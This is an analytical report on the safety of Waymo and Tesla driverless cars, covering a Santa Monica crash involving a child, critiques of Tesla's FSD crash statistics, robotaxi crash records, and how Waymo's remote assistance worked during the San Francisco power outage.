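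Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the approach speed mattered. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from 15.9 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). If the Waymo had been going 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance, the same braking would have stopped it just short of her.

The modeled human brakes later, so she would have needed a lower speed to stop in time. If she also brakes at 0.8 g and takes 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to react, she would have managed it from 12 mph. An attentive human driving at 12 mph would have done better than the Waymo did at 17 mph, despite reacting more slowly.

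A typical human would not necessarily have been driving that slowly. Many people would have gone by at 20 or 25 mph, and Waymo can fairly say its car was already well below the limit. Waymo says the girl came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, evidently the Suburban, so a human in the northbound lane could not easily have seen her coming either. The survey warns that an automated car can be too cautious, because a car that slows to a crawl past every parked vehicle is not very useful as transport.

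The street was beside a school at drop-off time, and the car had stopped in front of the school just before the collision. It had no passenger, so slowing down for a block would have had very little downside. The argument for driving at 12 or 15 mph is much stronger there than on an ordinary street, and it does not depend on hindsight about this child.

### Waymo's role in judging its own crash

Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed, which is true of the method. Engström and three colleagues, all Waymo employees, published their part in the academic journal *Accident Analysis & Prevention*. The reviewers assessed a way of estimating human reactions, but they did not check the simulation of the Santa Monica crash, which happened almost two years later.

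The company's post gives 14 mph as the impact speed for an attentive driver, but not the reaction time, braking force or intercept setting that produced this figure. It also gives no range, although attentive people differ in how fast they react. A range of impact speeds would be more accurate, and it might include some drivers who did as well as the car.

*Waymo simulated driving behavior* cautions that simulating a single crash is uncertain when the only evidence is a police report. Waymo had much better evidence here because its car recorded the whole event, but outsiders need that recording to repeat the calculation. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics center at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should share the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

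An independent study by Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested similar model drivers in a United Nations regulation and concluded that they needed substantial improvement, partly because they do not reflect how urgent a situation is. Waymo's model adjusts for urgency through the ramp-up time, so this criticism does not directly apply to it. But a benchmark can seem reasonable and still describe human drivers badly, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the result.

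Based on the evidence so far, the car probably reacted faster than an attentive person would have, but the 14 mph figure is one company's estimate. The simulation did not test whether the car drove better than a careful person would have, so that claim is unproven.

### The car standard and the aviation standard

In *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*, Peters asks how safe automated cars should have to be, and Smith responds by contrasting two ways of judging such a crash: a "car framework," in which the question is whether a change can save one more person, and an "aviation framework," in which any crash is a failure. In Smith's view, automated driving requires a shift from the first to the second.

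Waymo's defense fits the car standard. If an ordinary driver would have hit the girl harder, then replacing that driver with a Waymo did some good, even though it hit her. Plane crash investigators would still want to know why the accident happened and how to prevent the next one, even if another pilot would have crashed at a higher speed.

Smith would ask whether the system did at least as well as a human in the same situation, as well as a competing technology, and better than the last system that failed. The third test raises the standard over time, and it is relevant here because the Santa Monica crash was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

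Cruz asked what lessons the crash held and how it might have gone with a human driver. Peña replied with the comparison to an attentive human. He had said a moment earlier that Waymo was developing fixes for such incidents, but he did not name one for this crash. An obvious fix would be a lower speed near schools at drop-off time. Waymo could apply it to the whole fleet with one update, which is a good reason to hold the company to the stricter standard.

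### The NHTSA and NTSB investigations

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on January 28. It covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. The agency is investigating whether the car that struck the child used "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the company did after the impact. These questions bear on the car's approach speed, which Waymo took as given in its simulation.

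NHTSA sent Waymo 12 requests for information. It asked for video from the 30 seconds before contact, matched with the car's planned path and its predictions of where other people would go. It also asked how Waymo identifies school zones, how its cars detect groups of children, and how often each car had driven through a school zone. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the requests but none of the answers.

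The NTSB is conducting a separate investigation, to which Waymo and the Santa Monica police are parties. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, and it intends to recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. In September 2026, its case page still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation. NHTSA's evaluation also appears to be open. NHTSA announced a recall query on November 9, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), but that query concerns Waymo's behavior around school buses and does not resolve the Santa Monica case.

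## Tesla's safety figures and what they measure

Unlike Waymo's statistics, Tesla's came from cars with a driver at the wheel. According to Moravy, Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged travel 5.1 million miles on average before a major collision and 1.5 million before a minor one, roughly seven times as far as the US averages he gave of 699,000 and 229,000 miles. Moravy wrote that fully autonomous vehicles "will only further these compelling safety statistics", but he gave no crash figures for Tesla's robotaxis in his testimony.

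### Miles driven with a human supervising

Because supervised Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system, its crash figures reflect the driver's corrections as well as the software's performance. If the software misses a pedestrian in a crosswalk and the driver brakes in time, Tesla's statistics count the mile as crash-free. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former "data labelers", Tesla workers who review and annotate video from customers' cars. Two of them described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognized people in crosswalks. The reporters did not see the videos, and labelers see only the clips assigned to them, so these accounts cannot establish how often this happens.

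Moravy's figure doesn't show how safe the software would be on its own, which depends heavily on how often drivers prevent collisions. If drivers prevent half of the major collisions that the software would otherwise have, the software alone would go about 2.6 million miles between major collisions. If they prevent 99 out of 100, it would go only 51,000 miles, which is far worse than Tesla's US average.

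Data on how often drivers intervene would help distinguish the two cases. Tesla has such data. Screens in its Utah office displayed the miles between interventions, and one former employee told Reuters that the number went "up and down like the stock market".

Tesla's own evidence suggests that the drivers supervising FSD are paying attention. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of studies supporting requests for regulatory exemptions, covers 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America. The driver-monitoring system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5 percent of them, which Tesla presents as proof that drivers are attentive. But the more attentive the drivers are, the less the collision figures reveal about how safe the car would be without a driver.

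### How Tesla calculates the US average

The sevenfold claim is too high even for supervised driving, because Tesla uses a stricter definition of a crash for its own cars than for the US average. It counts a major collision when an airbag or another irreversible restraint deploys, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*. Tesla explains on its method page that it calculates the US average by dividing the miles driven by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Many of these crashes are too mild to set off an airbag, so the US average includes collisions that Tesla would not count as major for its own cars.

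The same federal data include airbag deployments. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, used them for Reuters to recheck an earlier Tesla claim that its cars went ten times as far between crashes with FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. When he counted only airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison, the figure fell to about three times as far. Tesla has since removed Autopilot from the figures but kept the tow-truck benchmark.

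Tesla replies that this database is the closest match in severity. The main alternatives are a database of all police-reported crashes, about 72 percent of which involve only property damage, and one limited to deaths. The closer match is a good reason to choose the database, but it does not explain why Tesla ignores its airbag records. Tesla also points to unreported crashes, but these are probably rare among crashes that need a tow truck.

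The mix of roads also inflates the result. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* discusses the highway figures Tesla published in November 2025, and Villpress gives the figures for other roads. The last row of the table shows Moravy's figures.

| Roads | Miles per major collision, FSD (Supervised) | Miles per major collision, Tesla's US average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 8.9 million | 1.5 million | 5.9 |
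| Other roads | 2.9 million | 505,000 | 5.7 |
| All | 5.1 million | 699,000 | 7.3 |

The overall ratio can be higher than the ratio on either kind of road, as it is here, because FSD users drive more of their miles on highways, where major collisions are about a third as common. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, puts the highway share of FSD miles in the November 2025 report at 64 percent. Tesla's averages imply only about 42 percent for the human benchmark. With the benchmark's mix of roads, FSD would go about 4 million miles per major collision, and the overall ratio would fall from 7.3 to 5.8. Applying Benedetti's correction as well would lower it to roughly two.

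Car age accounts for some of the remaining difference. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8 years old. Vehicles that old often lack automatic emergency braking. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Koopman told Reuters.

The average for minor collisions is weaker still because Tesla estimates it by scaling its US average for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. The 229,000-mile figure that Moravy gave the Senate therefore depends partly on data from Tesla's own cars, and any error in the major-collision average carries over to it.

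### Takeovers and missing data

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. At 60 mph, a car covers 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30.

Suppose FSD steers into the wrong lane and the driver takes over, swerves, loses control and hits a barrier eight seconds later. Tesla would leave this crash out of its FSD figures because FSD was off for more than five seconds before impact. The company says five seconds is enough to cover the time drivers need to notice a hazard and take control, but Koopman replies that surprised drivers can need much longer. The 30-second window errs in the other direction by including crashes that FSD had nothing to do with. Tesla could resolve this dispute by publishing the results for both windows.

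Tesla's figures may also omit some of the worst crashes, because Tesla collects the data automatically from its cars and a violent crash can destroy the equipment that sends it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. Tesla's report includes no separate figure for deaths.

Markey and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, raised most of these objections with NHTSA in a June letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They asked whether the agency had ever evaluated Tesla's claims and urged it to start requiring companies to report the miles they drive. When Reuters asked NHTSA about the claims, the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The FTC declined to comment.

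### The comparison with other Teslas

Tesla's best answer to its critics is a different comparison, with manually driven Teslas, which the method page describes as the "most direct and statistically valid" one. It largely removes the problem of car age and uses the same sensors and definition of a collision on both sides.

FSD's benefit is also much smaller when it is compared with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, such as automatic braking. Those cars went about 5 million highway miles per major collision. FSD went 8.9 million, which Koopman calculates is 1.8 times as far. EVWire reported more recent Tesla figures, which cover roughly 3 billion kilometers driven in North America in 2025. Major collisions were 45 percent less frequent with FSD on highways, 69 percent on arterial roads, 50 percent on urban roads and 40 percent on local streets. This means FSD went 1.7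 to 3.2 times as far between major collisions, depending on the road type, and the highway figure was again 1.8.

Separating road types makes this comparison fairer, but drivers still choose when to turn FSD on. Reuters cites research showing that drivers often avoid such systems in complicated traffic. FSD may also shut off in sun glare, leaving the human to drive the more dangerous stretch. People who use FSD may also be more careful than other drivers.

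These differences may not explain the whole reduction, and supervised FSD may well prevent some crashes. Koopman thinks a proper comparison could also show that driving with FSD is more dangerous than driving without it. Outsiders cannot check because Tesla does not share the underlying data.

### The robotaxi record

Two weeks after the hearing, Tech Brew (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who had written that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. Independent research has since made much progress on this question for Waymo, but not for Tesla.

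Motorhead dates the removal of Tesla's safety monitors to January 22, thirteen days before the hearing. Tesla North gives a somewhat earlier date for the first rides without them. The change was gradual. In May, Reuters reported that Tesla had about 50 robotaxis in Austin, some still with monitors, and that they kept to a limited, carefully mapped zone.

On July 22 Tesla's AI chief said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). But Motorhead's tally of federal reports shows three driverless crashes a month from May through July. Tesla must therefore have considered at least the six crashes in May and June not notable.

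In the newest tally, which covers July 2025 through September 2026, Motorhead counts 43 crashes, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles, or about 83,000 miles per crash. With only 24 crashes, the 95 percent range is 56,000 to 130,000 miles per crash. A remote employee was driving the car in five of the 43 crashes.

Motorhead emphasizes that driverless crashes rose to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew even faster. The cars had about one crash per 45,000 miles through July and one per 100,000 miles over the next two months. The improvement could be due to chance, but these figures do not show that the robotaxis were becoming more dangerous.

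Whether Tesla's robotaxis are safer than human drivers depends on how serious their crashes were. They crashed nearly three times as often as Tesla's own US average for minor collisions, but Tesla's federal reports, like Waymo's, include minor bumps. In Teoh and colleagues' study of Waymo, 22 percent of the crashes were serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla's robotaxis, they would have about 2.6 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for the human drivers in that study. If all 24 robotaxi crashes qualified, the rate would be 12 per million. The true share is probably above 22 percent because NHTSA narrowed its reporting rules in June 2025.

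The few known details suggest that many of the crashes were minor. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months of service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened in driverless service, at about 5 mph or less. The two crashes with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board.

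Motorhead mentions one driverless crash in August or September that sent someone to the hospital. It may be the Dallas crash described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. In that crash, a robotaxi hit a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders later reported seeking medical care. An injury rate based on one event would be nearly meaningless.

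The public can read about the pothole because the description in Tesla's report is now visible. In their June letter, Markey and Blumenthal complained that Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted crash details as confidential business information. In November, redactions were still a problem in reports of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems.

Crash reports would also miss some dangerous driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that the agency is considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition included three video links but cited no crashes. When NHTSA accepted it for review in October, the agency had not decided whether to open an investigation. NHTSA estimated that the petition concerned 1,000 vehicles.

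Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, questioned whether cameras alone are enough for a self-driving car. Waymo also uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Molla quotes Moravy's reply that people drive by vision and that each of Tesla's nine cameras has its own wiring to the central computer. Separate wiring helps if one camera breaks, but fog or low sun can affect several cameras at once. NHTSA is investigating at least nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which FSD failed in poor visibility. Those cars had, at least in principle, a human supervising them, which a driverless robotaxi would not have.

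### The Lemonade discount

In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade announced that it would cut its per-mile rates for Teslas by about 50 percent when FSD is on. Moravy called this "independent validation" based on data rather than projections, and Cruz mentioned it in his opening statement. An insurer's price is meaningful evidence because the company loses money if it underestimates the risk. But Moravy cited a news report about the discount, not the data behind it.

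An insurer can offer a discount without knowing why some miles are cheaper to cover. By Tesla's own averages, moving from the benchmark's mix of roads to FSD's would reduce major collisions by about 20 percent even if the software made no difference. Lemonade may also see the discount as a way to attract Tesla owners. Koopman notes that Tesla's overall losses are unremarkable in IIHS insurance data.

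A 50 percent discount also fits poorly with a sevenfold improvement, which would mean 86 percent fewer collisions. It is closer to the roughly twofold benefit in Tesla's comparison with its own cars, although premiums also cover costs that have little to do with driving, such as theft. Lemonade was pricing miles driven under human supervision, so its discount is not evidence about robotaxis.

### Autopilot deaths and the marketing dispute

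Cantwell told the committee that a 2024 NHTSA report had linked Autopilot to hundreds of crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. She added that safety advocates had linked 65 deaths to Tesla's automated systems. One victim was her constituent Jeffrey Nissen, a motorcyclist from Stanwood, Washington, who died in April 2024. Cantwell said Autopilot had failed to recognize his stopped motorcycle.

These counts are not death rates. Koopman puts Tesla's claimed total for FSD at 6.4 billion miles, over which ordinary American traffic would cause some 70 to 90 deaths. The advocates' count also covers Autopilot, which adds many more miles. The 65 deaths therefore do not show that Tesla's systems are deadlier than average driving, though fairly new cars used mostly on highways should do much better than average. The count may also be incomplete. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more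 fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths found in heavily redacted federal records.

Cantwell's stronger argument was that Tesla knew its system needed supervision but marketed it as Autopilot, and that California, not the federal government, forced a change. Markey and Blumenthal's letter cites a California judge's December 2025 ruling that the marketing was deceptive. A Florida jury had already returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla over an Autopilot crash that killed a 22-year-old woman. Tesla has appealed the verdict.

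Tesla usually replies that it tells drivers to pay attention. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page for customers, advertises "7x fewer major and minor collisions" and also warns that the features do not make the car autonomous. But a warning has limited use if the car lets drivers ignore it. According to Collision Repair Mag, NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged "was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". Tesla updated the software in a 2023 recall, and NHTSA is investigating whether the update was sufficient.

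Markey pressed Moravy on where drivers can use the systems. Moravy said that supervised FSD works on all public roads, while the robotaxis stay within a mapped area of Austin. Markey called it "outrageous" that Tesla does not prevent drivers from turning the systems on in unsafe conditions. Tesla can argue that a supervised car needs fewer limits because its driver can take over, but that argument again depends on the driver paying attention.

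Luján said he had evidence that Tesla salespeople were teaching buyers to defeat the checks that keep their hands on the wheel, using weighted devices sold on Amazon. About 1 hour and 21 minutes into the hearing, a senator asked for a commitment to "sending an order out and saying please stop that", according to *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*. This was almost certainly Luján asking Moravy to stop the salespeople. If he is right, some Tesla employees were undermining the supervision that the company's safety figures depend on.

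Tesla's leaders have also sent mixed messages. Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that the company was almost comfortable letting people text while FSD drove. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, asked for federal action over 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, according to *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026). Two months later Musk was promoting FSD as a way to make older people safer. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that the fine print still required the 93-year-old in Tesla's advertisement to watch the road, and that the drivers who most need such help may be the least able to supervise the system.

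## Remote assistance and remote driving at Waymo

Unlike Tesla's customer cars, which a person supervises from behind the wheel, Waymo's driverless cars can request help from a person in an operations center. When Markey asked about these people, Peña answered, "They provide guidance. They do not drive the vehicles." Markey called them critical safety employees who may need to "intervene in a split second", according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*. Peña's description fits what engineers call remote assistance, while having to intervene in a split second is closer to remote driving.

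### How the standards separate assistance from driving

The usual definitions come from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sets out the levels of automation. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision" of information or advice to a driverless car by a person elsewhere, so that the car can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. "Event-driven" means that the person helps when something comes up rather than monitoring the whole trip. The automated driving system (ADS) performs the entire dynamic driving task, even while it is getting help.

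Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all" of the driving task by a person elsewhere, including steering, braking and accelerating. It also includes the fallback, bringing the car to a safe stop after a fault. A remote driver watches the road for hazards and can overrule the automated driving system (ADS).

In one of the standard's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A person looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to go ahead. This is remote assistance, but it would be remote driving if the person steered the car around the bag. The standard treats telling the car where to pick up its next passenger as dispatch, which is separate from both.

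In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group affiliated with SAE, tried to clear up the confusion between remote assistance and remote driving. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) describes assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". Aurora, a driverless truck company, led the work on the definitions. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that under the best practice an assistant can make a suggestion, but only the automated driving system (ADS) determines how to carry it out safely.

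The line between remote assistance and remote driving is harder to draw than these definitions suggest, because driving involves decisions as well as movements. Engineers distinguish operational functions, such as turning the wheel, from tactical ones, such as deciding to pass a parked truck on the left. EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), a presentation at a European symposium, includes tactical functions in remote assistance but not operational ones. But J3016 counts planning a maneuver as part of the driving task, so a person who helps with tactics is, in a sense, helping to drive. A United Nations working group could not agree on definitions in this area, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

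The distinction matters for safety because losing the video feed has different consequences in the two jobs. If a remote driver loses it for two seconds at 40 mph, the car travels 117 feet with nobody in control. A remote assistant who loses the feed leaves a question unanswered, which is harmless as long as the car can keep driving or find a safe place to stop.

The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving also matters in law. The California DMV uses J3016 to decide which vehicles fall under its rules for automated cars. If a person in an office is steering a car when it hits someone, a court might well treat that person as the driver, although SAE International cautions that "driver" can mean something different in law than in engineering.

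Whether a car is "driverless" also depends on whether remote staff drive it or only assist it. J3016 states that "remote driving is not driving automation", so a car steered from an office still has a driver. A car that only gets occasional advice is driverless by this standard, though Smith would still say the company drives it.

### What happens when a car asks for help

Waymo explained its process in a letter to Markey on February 17, 2026, signed by Ryan McNamara, its head of operations. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) illustrates the process with a car that reaches a construction zone where cones narrow two lanes to one. Some cones are out of place and others have fallen over, and the car cannot confidently identify the open lane.

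When a car sends a request, Waymo's system matches it with an available assistant who has passed the certification test for that kind of request. Meanwhile, the ADS continues to make its own driving decisions and may slow or stop the car. The assistant looks at the scene and answers, for example, that the right lane is closed and the left one is open. The car checks the answer against what its sensors detect, then follows it, delays acting on it, or rejects it. The assistant returns to a general pool and may next help a car in another city.

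On average, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds", including the signal's travel time and the assistant's response time. Waymo's cars may send questions even when they could confidently proceed, and the company says they resolve a "vast majority" of them before an assistant replies. Waymo thus uses the term "assistance" more loosely than J3016, whose definition refers to situations the ADS cannot manage.

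Waymo's letter also describes a case in which a remote assistant proposed a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into its path. Waymo says it tests every software release to check that its cars still reject unsafe paths.

This check catches some mistakes better than others. The car can detect a cyclist or a wall in the path an assistant suggests. But in the construction zone, the car requested help because it could not tell which lane was closed, so it is less likely to detect a wrong answer, because the closed lane may look clear. Such mistakes do happen. In Austin, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer about a stopped school bus.

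Markey's phrase "split second" does not describe this process. Waymo says the ADS alone handles braking and evasive maneuvers, and an assistant who takes several seconds to answer could not prevent a collision. In Santa Monica, the car braked for the child on its own, and the assistant became involved afterwards. When a car detects a collision, an alert should reach the operations center in about 100 milliseconds, but the car is designed to pull over whether or not anyone confirms the collision.

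Miller argues that asking for help is a sign of good design, since a car that never asked would have to stop or guess. Taxi drivers radio their dispatchers for help too. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* points out that remote assistance also saves the company from sending someone out to a stuck car. Miller's argument is convincing as long as answers come quickly, because some questions hold the car up until someone replies.

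### The assistants and the Event Response Team

The simplest tasks are checking whether anyone is in the car and whether it is clean. Harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. Each assistant's account gives access only to the tools that person is certified to use. Assistants need a driver's license and five years of clean driving, although they never drive the cars. They retrain every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake loses the certification at once and must complete remedial training before returning to live work.

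Waymo reserves the most complex work for its Event Response Team, whose senior assistants all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for reports to regulators, and arrange towing. The assistant in Novi, Michigan, who called 911 after the Santa Monica crash was doing this kind of work.

The team also has a tool that comes closer to driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained team member can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 17, nobody had used the tool outside training.

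### Whether a drawn path or a 2 mph creep is still advice

J3016 lists a person giving a car a new pathway around a construction zone as an example of remote assistance. The car still steers and brakes, and at Waymo it can reject the path.

Still, "advice" understates the assistants' role. Markey had asked whether they may change a car's trajectory. Waymo answered that they do not "directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", which is consistent with the standard. But when a car accepts a path that it would not have chosen alone, the assistant has changed where it goes by making a driving decision that the car carries out.

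The 2 mph tool is harder to classify. In Waymo's favor, J3016 describes control of a car's motion as "real-time, sustained regulation", and a person who prompts a car to move at a preset speed and angle is not continuously adjusting anything. But the definition of remote driving includes performing only part of the driving task, and the prompt sets the car in motion along a fixed arc.

Whether this counts as remote assistance or remote driving probably depends on who watches for obstacles. If the car does, and can stop or refuse to move, the prompt resembles a very short suggested path. If the human has to notice a person standing on the shoulder, the human is doing part of the driving task. Waymo says in general that its cars can reject unsafe suggestions, but does not specify how this works with the tool.

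The definition from Britain's national standards body is less favorable to Waymo. It excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance (BSI, 2023), and moving a stopped car out of the way of fast traffic could easily qualify as one.

Even if the tool amounts to remote driving, it may still be a good idea. At 2 mph a car moves about 3 feet per second. With Waymo's typical US delay of 150 milliseconds each way, it would travel less than a foot while a picture reached the operator and a command came back. A car stopped in a freeway lane is in far more danger from the traffic behind it than from that delay. But the tool seems to conflict with a statement in the same part of the letter that no one at Waymo is "able to start driving an AV remotely".

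Waymo has less need for the tool while its freeway service is suspended. Before the pause in November, its cars had been using freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### How many questions 70 assistants could answer

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public summary of the letter, reports that about 70 remote assistants, including the Event Response Team, are on duty at any given time. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, so the full staff must be around 300 if each person works 40 hours.

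At the time Waymo had 3,000 cars, or 43 for each assistant on duty. The cars gave 400,000 rides and drove 4 million miles a week, or about 34 rides and 340 miles an hour for each assistant on duty.

These figures make it very unlikely that people are secretly driving the cars. At an average speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars would have to be moving at any moment to cover that distance, or about 23 for each remote assistant. One person cannot steer that many cars at once or watch them all closely.

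The same figures imply an upper limit on how often assistants can help. If each answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant can give at most 120 answers an hour, or about 3.5 for each of 34 trips.

| Assistant's time per answer | Most answers per assistant per hour | Most answers per trip | Average miles between answers at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 360 | 10.6 | 0.9 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
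| 1 minute | 60 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 0.9 | 11.3 |

The true rate could be far below any of these limits, because they are calculated as if assistants answered questions without a pause. A service that wants to reply within seconds needs people waiting for the next question. If assistants spend a tenth of their time answering, at 30 seconds per answer, they give about one answer every three trips. Members of the Event Response Team may also spend an hour on a single collision, which leaves fewer people for routine questions. The average also doesn't show how a Saturday evening differs from a Tuesday at 4 a.m.

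The limits also apply only to questions people answer. The cars resolve most of their questions before a person does, so they could send many more than the table shows without overloading anyone.

Waymo tracks remote assistance requests by city and time of day, and it grades assistants partly on how long they take. It refused to give Markey the request rate or its operator-to-vehicle ratios, calling them confidential business information. It also argued that the raw number of requests is not "material" to understanding how well the automated driving system performs. This is fair for requests the car resolves alone. But the share of trips that cannot continue without a human answer would be much more informative, and Waymo could publish it without revealing how its software works.

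Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen and will keep falling. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) shows that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by June. With that many cars and half a million rides a week, the same 70 assistants would each cover 57 cars and about 43 trips an hour, so requests per mile would have to fall for their workload to stay the same.

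### The San Francisco power outage

Averages also don't show what happens when many cars request help at the same time. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But sometimes a car asked an assistant to confirm that it could go and waited at the intersection for an answer.

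Waymo (2026) filed a timeline with the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars sat at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most of the city the next day.

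Delays can grow quickly once cars ask questions faster than remote assistants can answer them. Suppose assistants can answer 60 questions a minute. At 55 questions a minute, they keep up. At 80, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait more than three minutes. The stopped cars also block traffic, which may lead other cars to ask for help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and suggests that poor handling of the queue could have caused "spiraling delays" beyond those from a shortage of staff.

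Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted, under the state's reporting rules, as stops where a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says that not all of them involved dark signals and that some were due to ordinary traffic. In more than 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

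San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

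Waymo stressed in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published that week, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which shows that the software could usually handle them. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller and had not adapted them as the service grew. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

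Waymo blames the surge in requests. A lost connection would have been a different problem, because extra assistants cannot help a car they cannot reach. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An earthquake could easily cause both a surge in requests and lost connections, and Axios raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis blocking the roads in such a disaster.

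The outage also raises the question of whether Waymo's cars are fully Level 4, since a Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. Smith says a car is arguably only Level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for an answer where a human driver would not. But J3016 as written allows a car to stop in its own lane. Smith has tried for four years to get a minimum requirement added to the standard. The ambulance delay is a good argument for one, since a stop that is safe for the people in the car can still endanger someone else.

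Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. In March, it told city officials that it had also given its emergency hotline dispatchers more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. Reducing the questions makes more sense than keeping hundreds of extra assistants ready for a rare event. But the blackout setting only helps in blackouts, and a flood or wildfire would raise different questions.

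At that March hearing, Waymo declined to tell supervisors when it would increase its capacity to respond, how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic, or how many remote staff it had for each car. The figures it had published two weeks earlier did give a fleet-wide average of remote staff per car.

### The TÜV SÜD audit and the new rules

A month before the outage, Waymo (2025) announced that its remote assistance program had passed an independent audit. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, reviewed the training and procedures and spent several days observing work at an operations site. It concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC's 2023 best practice. According to Waymo's letter, the auditors also looked at cybersecurity and checked whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

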